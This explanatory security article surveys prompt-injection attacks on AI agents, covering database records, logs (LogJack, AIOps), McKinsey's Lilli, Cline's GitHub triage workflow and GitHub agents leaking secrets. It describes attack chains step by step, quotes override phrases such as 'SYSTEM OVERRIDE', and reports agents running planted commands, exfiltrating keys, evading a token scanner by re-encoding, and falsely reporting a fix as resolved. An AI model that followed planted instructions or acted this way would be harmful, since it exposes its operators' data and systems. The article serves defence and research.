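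Customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords. The company might have recovered the passphrase from the database's log of changes. Managed database services typically keep this log for days, but a self-hosted database may overwrite it within hours. The planted text took seven versions to become reliable, and it worked on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. These are old models now, and newer ones may refuse that wording.

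Ordinary access control could have prevented this attack, because an agent that sets priorities has no reason to write to the customer table and should not have been allowed to update the email column. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* says that ordinary access control could not stop the attack because the agent had that permission. This seems too strong, since the same article proposes an account limited to the priority column.

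The third case is harder to fix with table permissions. TrendAI simulated a bank's identity check in which a customer uploads a passport image, software extracts the text, and an agent copies the details into a database. The customer then reviews and confirms the record. Hidden instructions in one passport made the agent add details from other recent passports to a field in the attacker's record, and the confirmation page displayed them to the attacker.

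The agent had to use the passport table, so denying it access would have stopped the service. The right control is row-level security, which can limit the database account to the current customer's row. The agent's query for recent passports would then return only that row. SQLite, the small database system used in this test, doesn't have this feature, so a bank would need a system like Postgres and an account that isn't exempt from row-level security.

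TrendAI tried 200 planted texts on each of 13 models, for 2,600 runs in all. Most of the vendors had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one text. TrendAI presents this as evidence that the weakness is widespread and doesn't claim a general success rate. The result suggests that a patient attacker can probably find a wording that works, but it is weak evidence of how likely any particular wording is to succeed.

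### Old flaws that an agent can reach

A company's internal software often contains functions that no outsider was ever meant to call. Suppose the imaginary company's support staff have used an old function for years to look up a customer's export settings. In schematic form, the original query and its repair look like this:

```
Unsafe:  run("SELECT setting FROM exports WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
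Safe:    run("SELECT setting FROM exports WHERE customer = ?", [name])
```

The unsafe version pastes the name into the query. If a customer is called O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the quoted text early, and the database tries to interpret the remaining letters as SQL, which produces an error. In SQL injection, someone who can choose the name writes it so that the remaining text is valid SQL. The safe version is a parameterised query, in which the question mark holds a place for the name and the database treats an apostrophe as an ordinary character.

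The flaw is hard to exploit while staff choose names from a list. Once the company offers the function to its agent as a tool, the agent takes a customer name from a ticket and passes it to the function, so a stranger controls a value that only employees controlled before. The model could treat the entire ticket as data, obeying no planted instruction, and still copy the dangerous value into the tool call, so training models to resist prompt injection wouldn't remove the risk.

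Sean Park sums this up in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* by saying that dormant vulnerabilities become reachable. His example, the Postgres server, doesn't quite fit because that server existed only for agents to use.

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an earlier flaw of this kind in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, which put unchecked input straight into SQL. In Trend Micro's example, a support desk screens "pending" tickets for planted instructions before marking them "open". An attacker submits a ticket whose text breaks out of the query that stores it and creates a second ticket, already marked "open". The second ticket skips the screening and contains instructions for the agent. When the agent processes open tickets, it follows the instructions and emails a customer file to the attacker.

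The chain uses SQL injection to get the text past the check, then prompt injection to make the agent send the file. The later steps matter because staff and software tend to trust records already in their own database.

Trend Micro presents this as an illustration, not an attack on a real company. It reports that people had forked or copied the server more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it in May 2025. That count doesn't show how many companies were running the server, which was, by its own description, a reference implementation unsuitable for production. When Trend Micro reported the flaw in June, Anthropic replied that an archived demonstration was out of scope, and no patch was planned.

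Trend Micro's proposed fix lets the agent send values separately from the query, as in the safe version above, and blocks queries that stack several statements together. But the agent still writes the SQL. If it pastes a ticket's text into the query itself, the placeholders don't protect the database, and a single harmful statement can still get through. Parameterised queries work best when a programmer writes the query in advance and the agent supplies only the values. Datadog makes the related point that companies often want more open-ended tools for their agents than traditional security practice would allow.

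The Postgres and SQLite examples are both flaws in MCP servers. They suggest that agents will also expose old flaws in a company's own internal functions. This is an inference, but it requires no new kind of bug. Similar flaws also occur outside databases. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reports that researchers at Cyata found flaws in another reference server, for the version-control system Git, that attackers could exploit through prompt injection to reach files and in some cases run code.

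### From the database back to the model: McKinsey's Lilli

An attacker can also do the reverse and use a database flaw to change what a model reads. In February 2026 the security startup CodeWall pointed an autonomous hacking agent at Lilli, an internal AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. The agent had no password, but CodeWall claims in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that it had full read and write access to the production database within two hours.

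The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, the addresses at which software accepts requests. Twenty-two required no login, and one of these stored users' searches in the database. Requests arrived as JSON, a format made of pairs of names and values. Lilli's developers had parameterised the values, but their software pasted the names into the SQL. D'Angelo explains in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that placeholders protect values but not the names of tables and columns. The database's error messages revealed a little more about the query on each attempt, and after fifteen attempts the agent was receiving live data.

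CodeWall says it could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that determine how the assistant answers and what it refuses. Someone with write access could have changed these prompts for every employee without altering any code. CodeWall says an altered prompt might make Lilli give bad financial advice or put confidential material into its answers, but it does not report changing one.

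The agent also found 3.68 million passages that Lilli used for retrieval. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that they were in the same databases as the prompts. An attacker who could rewrite these passages could plant instructions in a trusted company document without sending anyone an email. But CodeWall claims only that anyone could read the passages, so the possibility of rewriting them is an inference.

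Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, finds the vulnerability credible but thinks CodeWall overstated what it had demonstrated. CodeWall's post doesn't distinguish data the agent could have reached from data it opened or copied. The large totals may be row counts, and CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence to settle this. Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour claim and questions whether McKinsey's disclosure policy authorised a search of this production system. D'Angelo notes that outsiders can't verify every count or step. CodeWall sells automated security testing, so it has a commercial interest in a dramatic account.

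McKinsey acknowledged the problems and fixed them quickly. It told The Register that an outside forensic investigation had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. This is compatible with much of CodeWall's account, since the statement is about client information and CodeWall also describes seeing an employee identifier and individual employees' search histories. Neither side has published enough to establish how much the agent read.

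Kiledjian also considers CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail" too absolute. A company that logs database changes or keeps versions of its prompts could detect such a change, and he recommends doing both. Narrower permissions would also help. If the account behind Lilli's search function had been able to write only to the search history, an attacker could not have used the same flaw to change the prompts.

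## From a log line to cloud commands: the LogJack experiment

Logs are the records that software writes as it runs, noting events such as a failed payment or a slow request. They often store text that customers typed, as a side effect. Engineers read logs to find out what went wrong, and some companies now give this work to an operations agent, which looks for the cause of a fault and then proposes a fix or carries it out. This is called AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. An agent that repairs systems needs authority over them, so an attacker who can get it to run a command may be able to change the company's cloud account.

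*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often eight models ran a command they found in a log. Shah, who works at Amazon but did the study independently, tested the models on 9 and 10 April 2026.

### How an outsider writes to a log

When the imaginary company's export function fails, an engineer may be unable to reproduce the fault unless the log shows what the function was working on. Programmers therefore often copy the input into the error message. This lets a customer put text into the log by typing something the function can't handle, even without an account in the company's cloud.

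Web servers work in much the same way. Each request from a browser includes the address of a page and a line called the User-Agent, which identifies the browser. If the page doesn't exist, the server may log both. The log entry for a failed login usually includes the attempted username. The sender can put any text in these fields.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, present what they call the first security analysis of AIOps. They distinguish their attack from log injection, an older technique that uses special characters to forge or cut off log entries. Strict formatting rules can prevent log injection, but Pasquini and colleagues point out that these rules don't help against their attack. An ordinary English sentence in a username field breaks no formatting rule, and a language model will still read it.

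### How Shah tested the models

Shah wrote 42 records and stored them in real Amazon cloud resources. Some were entries in CloudWatch, Amazon's log service. Others imitated error reports, the output of software builds, audit events and the logs of small cloud programs. Thirty-two of the records contained an attack. Six of these attacks aimed at remote code execution, and the other 26 tried to get the agent to widen permissions, send data out, create resources or change settings. The remaining ten were harmless controls with realistic errors or reports of incidents that staff had already resolved.

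Some attack texts were obvious, with phrases such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Others resembled routine advice or split the command across several lines. One disguised entry contained a permission error and a "resolution" with an invented procedure number. The resolution was to grant the application's role very broad rights over the cloud account. An engineer in a hurry might take the entry for a colleague's note.

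The agent had three tools for reading the records and two for issuing commands, one for Amazon's cloud and one for the shell. Shah's software intercepted every command and ran none of them. Each conversation stopped after eight turns, or as soon as the agent issued a command the software classified as dangerous.

Each model received each record five times under each of three instructions. The "active" instruction said that the agent could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" instruction added that the agent should report its findings and not execute any fixes. The "encouraged" instruction told the agent to execute a fix directly once it had found one.

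Shah recorded an exact execution when the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. Shah also used a broader measure that included any dangerous command, even one the model wrote itself.

### Which models ran the planted commands

All columns except "passive" give results under the active instruction. The percentages for attacks are out of 160 trials per model (32 texts, five trials each), and those for harmless records are out of 50.

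| Model | Exact planted command | Any dangerous command | Noticed the attack | Attempted code execution | Exact planted command, passive | Dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 29 of 30 | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 29 of 30 | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 22 of 30 | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 8 of 30 | 0.6% | 0% |
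| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 15 of 30 | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 5 of 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0 of 30 | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% |

Six of the eight models attempted remote code execution. The other two, both Claude models, never did under any instruction. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rates of exact execution, but they were old when Shah tested them, so their age may explain part of the difference between models.

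The wording of the planted text mattered a great deal. GPT-4o resisted one entry containing "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five trials, then ran the planted command from the entry with the invented procedure number in all five. Devstral justified running that kind of command by writing that the resolution was "documented in the logs". It seems to have treated the log as a source of authority, even though strangers can put text in it.

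Telling the agent not to apply fixes reduced exact execution to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30% of trials and attempted code execution in 7 of 30. The instruction takes only one sentence, so a company that wants only a diagnosis should include it. But the agent then no longer repairs anything, and Llama's result shows that some models don't follow the instruction. Removing the tools that make changes enforces the same restriction more reliably.

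For the encouraged instruction, Shah reports only the code-execution trials and the harmless records. Five models attempted code execution more often, most clearly GPT-4o, which went from 22 to 28 of 30 trials. Llama's attempts fell from 29 to 19, and Shah doesn't explain why.

### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the attack in 71.9% of trials, yet it issued a dangerous command in 19.4%. Sonnet came up with these commands itself while investigating or trying to repair the fault, and none of them were the planted commands. Shah concludes that noticing an attack and resisting it are separate abilities.

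The conclusion is probably right, but these two totals don't establish it. Sonnet failed to notice the attack in 45 trials and issued a dangerous command in 31, so all 31 could have been among the 45. The same is possible for Opus. Gemini 2.5 Pro provides better evidence. It recognised one planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have sent data to the attacker, but it ran the rest, which changed a setting in what the scenario presented as a production system.

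A model can also resist an attack without flagging it. Sonnet raised no alarm in 45 trials, and it did not run the planted command in any of them. Counting an agent's warnings is therefore a poor way for a company to measure how safe the agent is.

Opus issued dangerous commands on 18% of the harmless records, slightly more often than on the attacks, so it is hard to attribute all of its dangerous commands to the attacks. Sonnet issued none on harmless records, so the planted text probably did influence its behaviour. Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of harmless records. As Shah points out, an agent that runs whatever commands it reads in a log is dangerous even without an attacker. The passive instruction eliminated this behaviour in all eight models.

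### What the cloud providers' filters caught

Shah also passed the records through filters that cloud providers sell to detect prompt injection. The filters only recorded their results, so they had no effect on the models.

Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected 1 of the 32 attack texts, an entry containing "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Google's Model Armor detected none. An open-source classifier from the company ProtectAI also caught one but raised a false alarm on a harmless record. Amazon's Bedrock filter did not inspect tool results, so it could not detect any of the attacks. Shah's claim that log formatting defeated all three providers' filters therefore doesn't really apply to Amazon. But a customer who assumes that Amazon's filter covers everything the agent reads would be just as exposed.

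The filters that inspected the texts could recognise them once Shah removed the log formatting. Shah suggests this is because developers train such classifiers on direct phrases like "ignore previous instructions", while timestamps, service names and error messages make a planted command look like ordinary operational text. Pasquini and colleagues had similarly found that Microsoft's filter and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all the planted texts in their own tests, and that a research detector called DataSentinel caught 15%.

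Shah also had the filters check the commands that the agents issued. This worked somewhat better, because a dangerous command has a recognisable form however the attacker disguised the text around it. Shah doesn't report a detection rate for this check. Google responded to Shah's report by saying that "safety guardrail bypasses in our AI products are not in scope" for its reward programme. Shah also reported the Azure result to Microsoft.

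### How far LogJack's results reach

LogJack tests one part of the attack, from the agent reading a planted record to it requesting a command. Shah put the records into the cloud account directly, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could get them there. Some of the records read like complete log entries, whereas a customer usually controls only one field of an entry. None of the requested commands ran, so the results don't show whether a sensibly configured cloud account would have refused them.

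The agent's tools were also unusually permissive. Many companies would not let an agent run arbitrary commands, so Shah calls the results an upper bound on the impact of such attacks. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on operations agents in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change systems. They want each increase in an agent's authority to come with checks it cannot bypass, such as policy tests, approvals and automatic rollback, but LogJack's agent had no such checks.

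Shah alone wrote the attack texts, labelled their difficulty, and wrote the patterns used to flag dangerous commands. Nobody validated these patterns, and they could wrongly flag a reasonable command that touches credentials or permissions. This problem affects the exact-execution figures less, because the command also had to match the planted one.

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.9% to 91.2% for Llama and 0% to 2.3% for Sonnet. These intervals treat the 160 trials as independent, but each text appears five times, and a model that runs a command once will tend to run it again. The uncertainty about how a model would respond to different texts is therefore wider than these intervals. Sonnet's 0% means that all 32 handmade texts failed, but an attacker who keeps adjusting the wording might succeed.

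### From a web request to a false diagnosis

Before LogJack, Pasquini and colleagues did test how an outsider's text gets into the logs. Their study covered telemetry in general, which includes logs, performance measurements, and records of how requests travel between services. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the company's internal systems and can use only its public website or programming interface.

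The attack tool first explores the site and lists every address that accepts input. It then sends malformed requests with the planted text in each field it can change, and requests pages that don't exist. The attacker doesn't have to know which fields the company logs, because some of the requests will probably end up in the logs. On a test version of a social network, 120 requests produced 29 log records containing the planted text.

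These errors can also start the agent. In the main experiments, more than 100 page errors within a minute triggered an alert, which set the agent to work on the logs the attacker had just filled. When the researchers ran the agent without an alert, the attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

The planted text gave a false cause and a matching remedy. In one example, the text attributed the page errors to the web server's version and recommended adding an outside software source and upgrading from it. If the attacker controlled that source, the upgrade would install the attacker's code. In a detailed example, an agent running on GPT-4o checked several performance measurements, then read the logs and accepted the planted explanation.

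It also added the exact version of the server software to its report, which was not in the planted text. Such details make human review less reliable, because the engineer gets a wrong diagnosis supported by correct facts about the company's own system. LogJack's passive results don't measure this danger. Shah scored commands, so an agent that recommended the planted fix to an engineer without running any commands would have counted as resisting.

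Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with three applications, two agent designs, two models and three malicious remedies. The agents proposed the attacker's remedy in about 90% of trials, 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. The researchers used another model to judge whether each proposal matched the attacker's remedy, and found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. In the hardest application to attack, a hotel booking system, outsiders could control only the web addresses in the request logs. URL encoding garbled the attacker's text, but the attack still succeeded 82% of the time.

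For comparison, LogJack also tested ten standard prompt injections, such as a command to ignore previous instructions, and none worked. The agent identified them as malicious in about half of the attempts and ignored most of the rest. Agents that looked well protected against these attacks were still easy to mislead with a plausible diagnosis.

Both models are old now. Each trial ended with the remedy, so the study doesn't show an attacker then breaking into the weakened system. But the attack needed no special access and was easy to repeat.

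### Masking the text that outsiders wrote

An operations agent often doesn't need to read the outsider's text. To diagnose a failed login, the agent may only need to know that some user failed to log in, not the username. Pasquini and colleagues relied on this fact to build AIOpsShield, a sanitiser that sits between the telemetry and the agent.

Before the agent goes into service, the company runs the attack tool against its own application with a unique marker in place of the planted text. It then searches its telemetry for the marker. An outsider can write to any field where the marker appears. For each type of affected record, the software makes a template that separates this field from the parts the application generates. A language model writes the templates for loosely structured logs, and the software tests them on examples filled with random characters. The researchers recommend that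 a person also check the templates.

When the agent later asks for logs, the sanitiser compares each record with the templates and replaces the outsider's text with a label. Here is a simplified example:

```
Before: Login failed: user [planted diagnosis and remedy] is not registered
After:  Login failed: user User#12 is not registered
```

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in fifty times. Engineers can still access the original records.

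The sanitiser produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel system and 132 for an online shop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with it in place, every attack failed. The sanitiser masks a field regardless of how the text in it is worded, so rewording an attack wouldn't get it through that field.

The LogJack experiment also tested whether masking made the agent worse at its job. Across 12 repair and diagnosis tasks with three runs each, the agent succeeded 18 times without the sanitiser and 17 times with it. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the tasks were variants of only two faults, a misconfigured port and a missing database user, and the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions.

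Some faults depend on what the user typed. If the company's export function fails for a customer called O'Brien because of the apostrophe, an agent that sees only "User#12" is missing the most useful clue. An engineer could still find the name in the original log, but the agent would have to ask for help.

The sanitiser can also miss records from an input field that the marker never reached during setup, because no template will cover them. It would presumably also miss new error messages added by a software update, so a company would have to repeat the setup as its application changes. Some logs contain free text with no structure that a template can capture. The researchers say that the sanitiser can't stop an attacker who compromises a tool or another source that the agent reads. Several of LogJack's categories would be difficult for it, such as build output, in which a malicious software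 component can print any text.

### Attacks on commercial products

Researchers have also planted text in the logs of commercial services. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes an attack on Google's assistant for its cloud customers. When a user asked the assistant to analyse a log containing planted instructions, the assistant could show the user a convincing phishing link, or the attacker could try to exploit the assistant's connections to other services. Tenable rated the flaw as medium severity. *Read Between The Logs* (2025), a conference talk by the researcher who discovered the flaw, also lists theft of data about cloud resources as a possible result.

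No one seems to have published a repeat of LogJack on newer models. In the closest later test, in August 2026, the security startup Tenet attacked agents connected to three widely used services. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that one of these attacks succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 is the model that never ran a planted command verbatim in LogJack.

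That attack used Cloudflare, which protects websites and can also manage their domain settings. The attacker puts text in the User-Agent line of a request that Cloudflare's firewall will block and record word for word. When someone asks an agent to review the event, the agent mistakes the text for a security finding and tries to fix it by changing the company's domain records, which sends visitors and email to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent also reported the problem as resolved.

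Tenet's figure doesn't contradict Shah's, because Tenet used a different agent and different texts, and counted success differently. Tenet also says that in a laboratory test it had one AI agent develop an attack against another, using each refusal to find wording that the target would accept. Shah's texts stayed the same, so it is risky to assume that Sonnet's 0% in LogJack would hold against other attacks. Tenet sells protection for agents, so its success rates deserve some caution until somebody else reproduces them.

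The other two services are Datadog, which collects logs, and Sentry, which collects error reports. Websites that use them often include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. An attacker can copy this key and use it to send a fake report. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. In the Datadog demonstration, an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, and the agent ran the attacker's program, which stole cloud credentials. In the Sentry demonstration, Sentry's own AI agent presented the planted fix as its finding and passed it to a coding agent, which accepted it and ran the attacker's code. Masking individual fields wouldn't help much here, because the attacker writes the whole report.

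Tenet had demonstrated an earlier version of the Sentry attack in June, with a reported success rate of 85% across Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the weakness but would not remove its underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one specific text, but an attacker can presumably avoid it by rewording the text.

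In those tests, the agents ran the planted code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. To follow such an instruction, a model has to identify which data is untrusted, and a fake report formatted like Sentry's own advice is designed to pass as trusted. LogJack's passive instruction worked better for most models, perhaps because it prohibited every fix, so they didn't have to judge which data to trust.

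## From a GitHub issue to a published software package: Cline

When an operations agent runs a planted command, the damage starts in the company's own cloud account, but an agent in a build pipeline can spread damage to a project's users, because the pipeline produces the software they install. In February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of users. The theft probably began when an AI agent read the title of a GitHub issue.

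### How a build pipeline works

Before people can use a program, its developers have to test it, package it and upload it to a registry, a public store that other computers download from. npm is the main registry for JavaScript packages, while the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX distribute extensions for code editors. A build pipeline automates the testing, packaging and uploading. GitHub's pipeline service is GitHub Actions.

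A project's maintainers tell GitHub Actions what to do in files called workflows. Each workflow lists the steps of a job and the event that starts it, such as a code change, a new issue or a time of day. A job then runs roughly like this:

1. GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, and the job copies the project's code onto it.
2. GitHub hands the machine the secrets that the workflow asks for. These are keys and tokens that the maintainers saved in the project's settings. They usually become environment variables, named values that programs on the machine can read.
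3. The job downloads the other packages that the project depends on. This can take minutes, so a job may save the downloaded folder in a cache, and later jobs can copy the folder back.
4. The job does its own work. A release job builds the package and uploads it to the registry with a publishing token.
5. GitHub throws the machine away, but the cache remains.

The publishing token is the most valuable of these secrets. npm accepts a new version from whoever holds the token and doesn't check that the version matches the project's public code. A package can also contain a script that runs when somebody installs it, before they open the program.

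### An issue title that could run commands

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that used Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues and write a first response. *Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) describes how a stranger could take over this workflow. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands, edit files and access the web.

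The job's other permissions were narrow. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), explains that the job could write to issues and read the code but not change it. The job had no publishing token, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key for Cline's paid access to Claude.

The workflow pasted each issue's title into the agent's prompt. Role tags couldn't have marked the title as a stranger's text, because it arrived in the same block as the maintainers' instructions. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline, but it could lead to an attacker-controlled copy of the repository. The attacker's code was in the package's install script, so it ran before the model could inspect it.

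Khan tried this in a copy of Cline's repository, with his own Claude key. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. That model is now nearly a year old, and newer ones may not follow the instruction in the same title.

### From the triage job to the release job

An attacker who got this far controlled only a temporary machine that held little of value, but could use the cache to reach other jobs. Jobs that run on a project's main branch share one cache, and any of them can write to it, even if its workflow doesn't configure caching. Willison (2026) points out that Cline's triage and nightly release workflows used the same name for their cached packages. Different names would not have helped much, since code running in one job can save a folder under whatever name the other job expects.

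GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cached folder, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub deletes the least recently used folders when a project's cache grows beyond 10 GB. An attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine folder, then save a tampered one under the same name. GitHub used to do this clean-up only once every 24 hours. In November 2025 it began deleting folders as soon as a cache exceeded the limit, which, according to Khan, made the attack much easier. He had also published a tool that automates the attack.

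Cline's nightly job published a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC. If the job restored a tampered folder, the attacker's code would run on a machine that held the publishing tokens.

The job for regular releases did not use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve those releases. Neither precaution protected regular users, because the nightly tokens could also publish regular versions. The two extension stores tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and on npm Cline used the same package for nightly and regular releases. Anyone with a nightly token could upload a regular version directly, without going through Cline's pipeline or getting a maintainer's approval.

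### The warning, the theft and the release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number that appeared to be automated. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

By then, somebody else had probably used it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched an archive of public GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. An account called "glthub-actions", with an L where "github" has an i, had opened the issue twelve minutes after copying Cline's repository. About five minutes later it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

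The original title closely followed the wording of Khan's tests. Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test repository had been public until recently, but denied that the account was his. The issue was planted twelve days before Khan published his article, so his public test repository may have helped the attacker more than the article did.

Khan had meanwhile been watching Cline's public build records. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly jobs failed at a clean-up step without producing any output. This step very rarely fails on its own, but Khan's own cache tool causes it to fail when the tool doesn't install properly.

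After Khan's article appeared, Cline began replacing its publishing tokens. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have npm and OpenVSX credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token, but its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

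At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used this token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was available for about eight hours before Cline published a clean version, deprecated the bad one and revoked the right token. It was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Cline checked its editor extensions and found no unauthorised versions.

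The program inside version 2.3.0 was identical to the previous release. The attacker had added only an install script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's computer and can use its files and terminal. Likhith, who writes for the security company StepSecurity, calls this a persistent foothold because OpenClaw runs a background service. Endor Labs, another security company, rates the impact as low because the installation did not include or start that service. Endor Labs' assessment better fits what the release did, but the same script could have installed a program that stole users' keys.

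### Which steps have evidence behind them

| Link | What Khan did | What is known of the later attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Plant instructions in an issue title | Tested in a copy of the repository | An archived record shows the issue in Cline's own repository |
| Get the agent to run outside code | Worked in all his attempts | Likely, but the attacker deleted the scripts |
| Tamper with the cache | Described for Cline; he had used the technique elsewhere | Inferred from the failed nightly jobs |
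| Steal the publishing tokens | Described | Somebody held the npm token, by an unconfirmed route |
| Publish an unauthorised version | Described | Confirmed by Cline |

Rizwan describes how an attacker could have used the issue to get the token, but doesn't cite records showing that this attacker did. The unauthorised release is certain, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Prompt injection is the most likely explanation, because someone planted an issue, odd failures followed three days later, and an outsider then had a working token.

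Bargury is highly confident that the account that opened the issue also published the release. This is harder to establish, because almost three weeks separate the two events and anyone could have used the same flaw in the meantime. He also thinks the person was a bug hunter making a point, because the account had tested one of the software company New Relic's repositories a day or two earlier and the package it supposedly added to Cline was not malware. This is plausible, though The Hacker News (2026) reported that month that the publisher's identity and aims were unclear.

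### Three more agents that gave up their secrets

In April 2026, *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) showed that three widely used agents for GitHub projects could leak secrets in a similar way, so the problem extended beyond Cline's careless configuration. Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's agent first, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test the same kind of attack on Google's and GitHub's agents.

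| Agent | Its job | Where the planted text was | What leaked | Where the attacker could read it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Checks proposed code for flaws | Title of a pull request | Anthropic key and GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Responds to issues | Title and comments of an issue | Gemini key | A public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
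| GitHub Copilot agent | Writes code for an assigned issue | Hidden part of an issue | Three GitHub and Copilot tokens and a job credential | A file in a pull request | $500 |

Each agent published the secrets on GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them. Anthropic's agent presented the stolen keys as a "security finding". The attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents could start without any action by the project's staff. For Copilot, a developer had to assign the issue to the agent. But the attacker's instructions were in an HTML comment, which GitHub's normal view doesn't display, so the developer would have seen only a harmless request.

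Copilot's agent had three protections that the other two lacked. GitHub removed sensitive environment variables before the agent ran a shell command, but two other programs on the same machine still held them, and a command could read them there. A scanner checked new code for anything that looked like a token. The agent got past it by writing the tokens in a different encoding. A firewall limited the sites the machine could contact, but it had to allow GitHub, and the agent sent the file there. The attack on Copilot's office version also used trusted domains.

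By default, GitHub does not give secrets to pull requests from outsiders' copies of a repository, so the attack on Anthropic's agent works only against projects whose maintainers have changed that setting. Guan says such projects exist. He does not report using the stolen credentials to change a project or publish a package, so his work covers only the first half of the Cline chain, up to the theft.

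### What the vendors fixed and whom they told

Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 out of 10, but told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked the command he had used to list the secrets and added a warning to the documentation, but Guan points out that another ordinary command reveals the same information. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. After he sent evidence from the agent's code, GitHub reopened the report, called the problem an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

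None of the three vendors published an advisory or requested a CVE number, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Companies' scanners that look for these numbers therefore could not warn them about these agents. Many projects also "pin" a workflow to one version of a tool, which prevents unexpected changes but keeps old flaws in place. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that he was certain some users were pinned to a vulnerable version.

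The Next Web suggests in the vendors' defence that prompt injection is a grey area, because the fault lies partly in the model's behaviour and fixes are only partial. A CVE identifier is most useful when it points to a version that fixes the problem, and Anthropic's change did not fix it. But users still needed to know that the agent could leak their keys, and EchoLeak, also a prompt injection flaw, did receive a CVE identifier. Cline did publish an advisory for its bad release, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces.

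The problem persisted in August. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that the security company Novee presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that one untrusted GitHub issue could be enough to compromise an automated workflow.

### An assistant that copied repositories to an approved site

An attacker may want a company's private code more than its publishing tokens. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, described a test of this kind in a September 2026 report, which Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises. Mandiant's testers targeted a company's internal AI assistant, which managed code repositories and build pipelines. They told the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository of their own. The assistant then copied sensitive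 internal repositories to the testers' repository.

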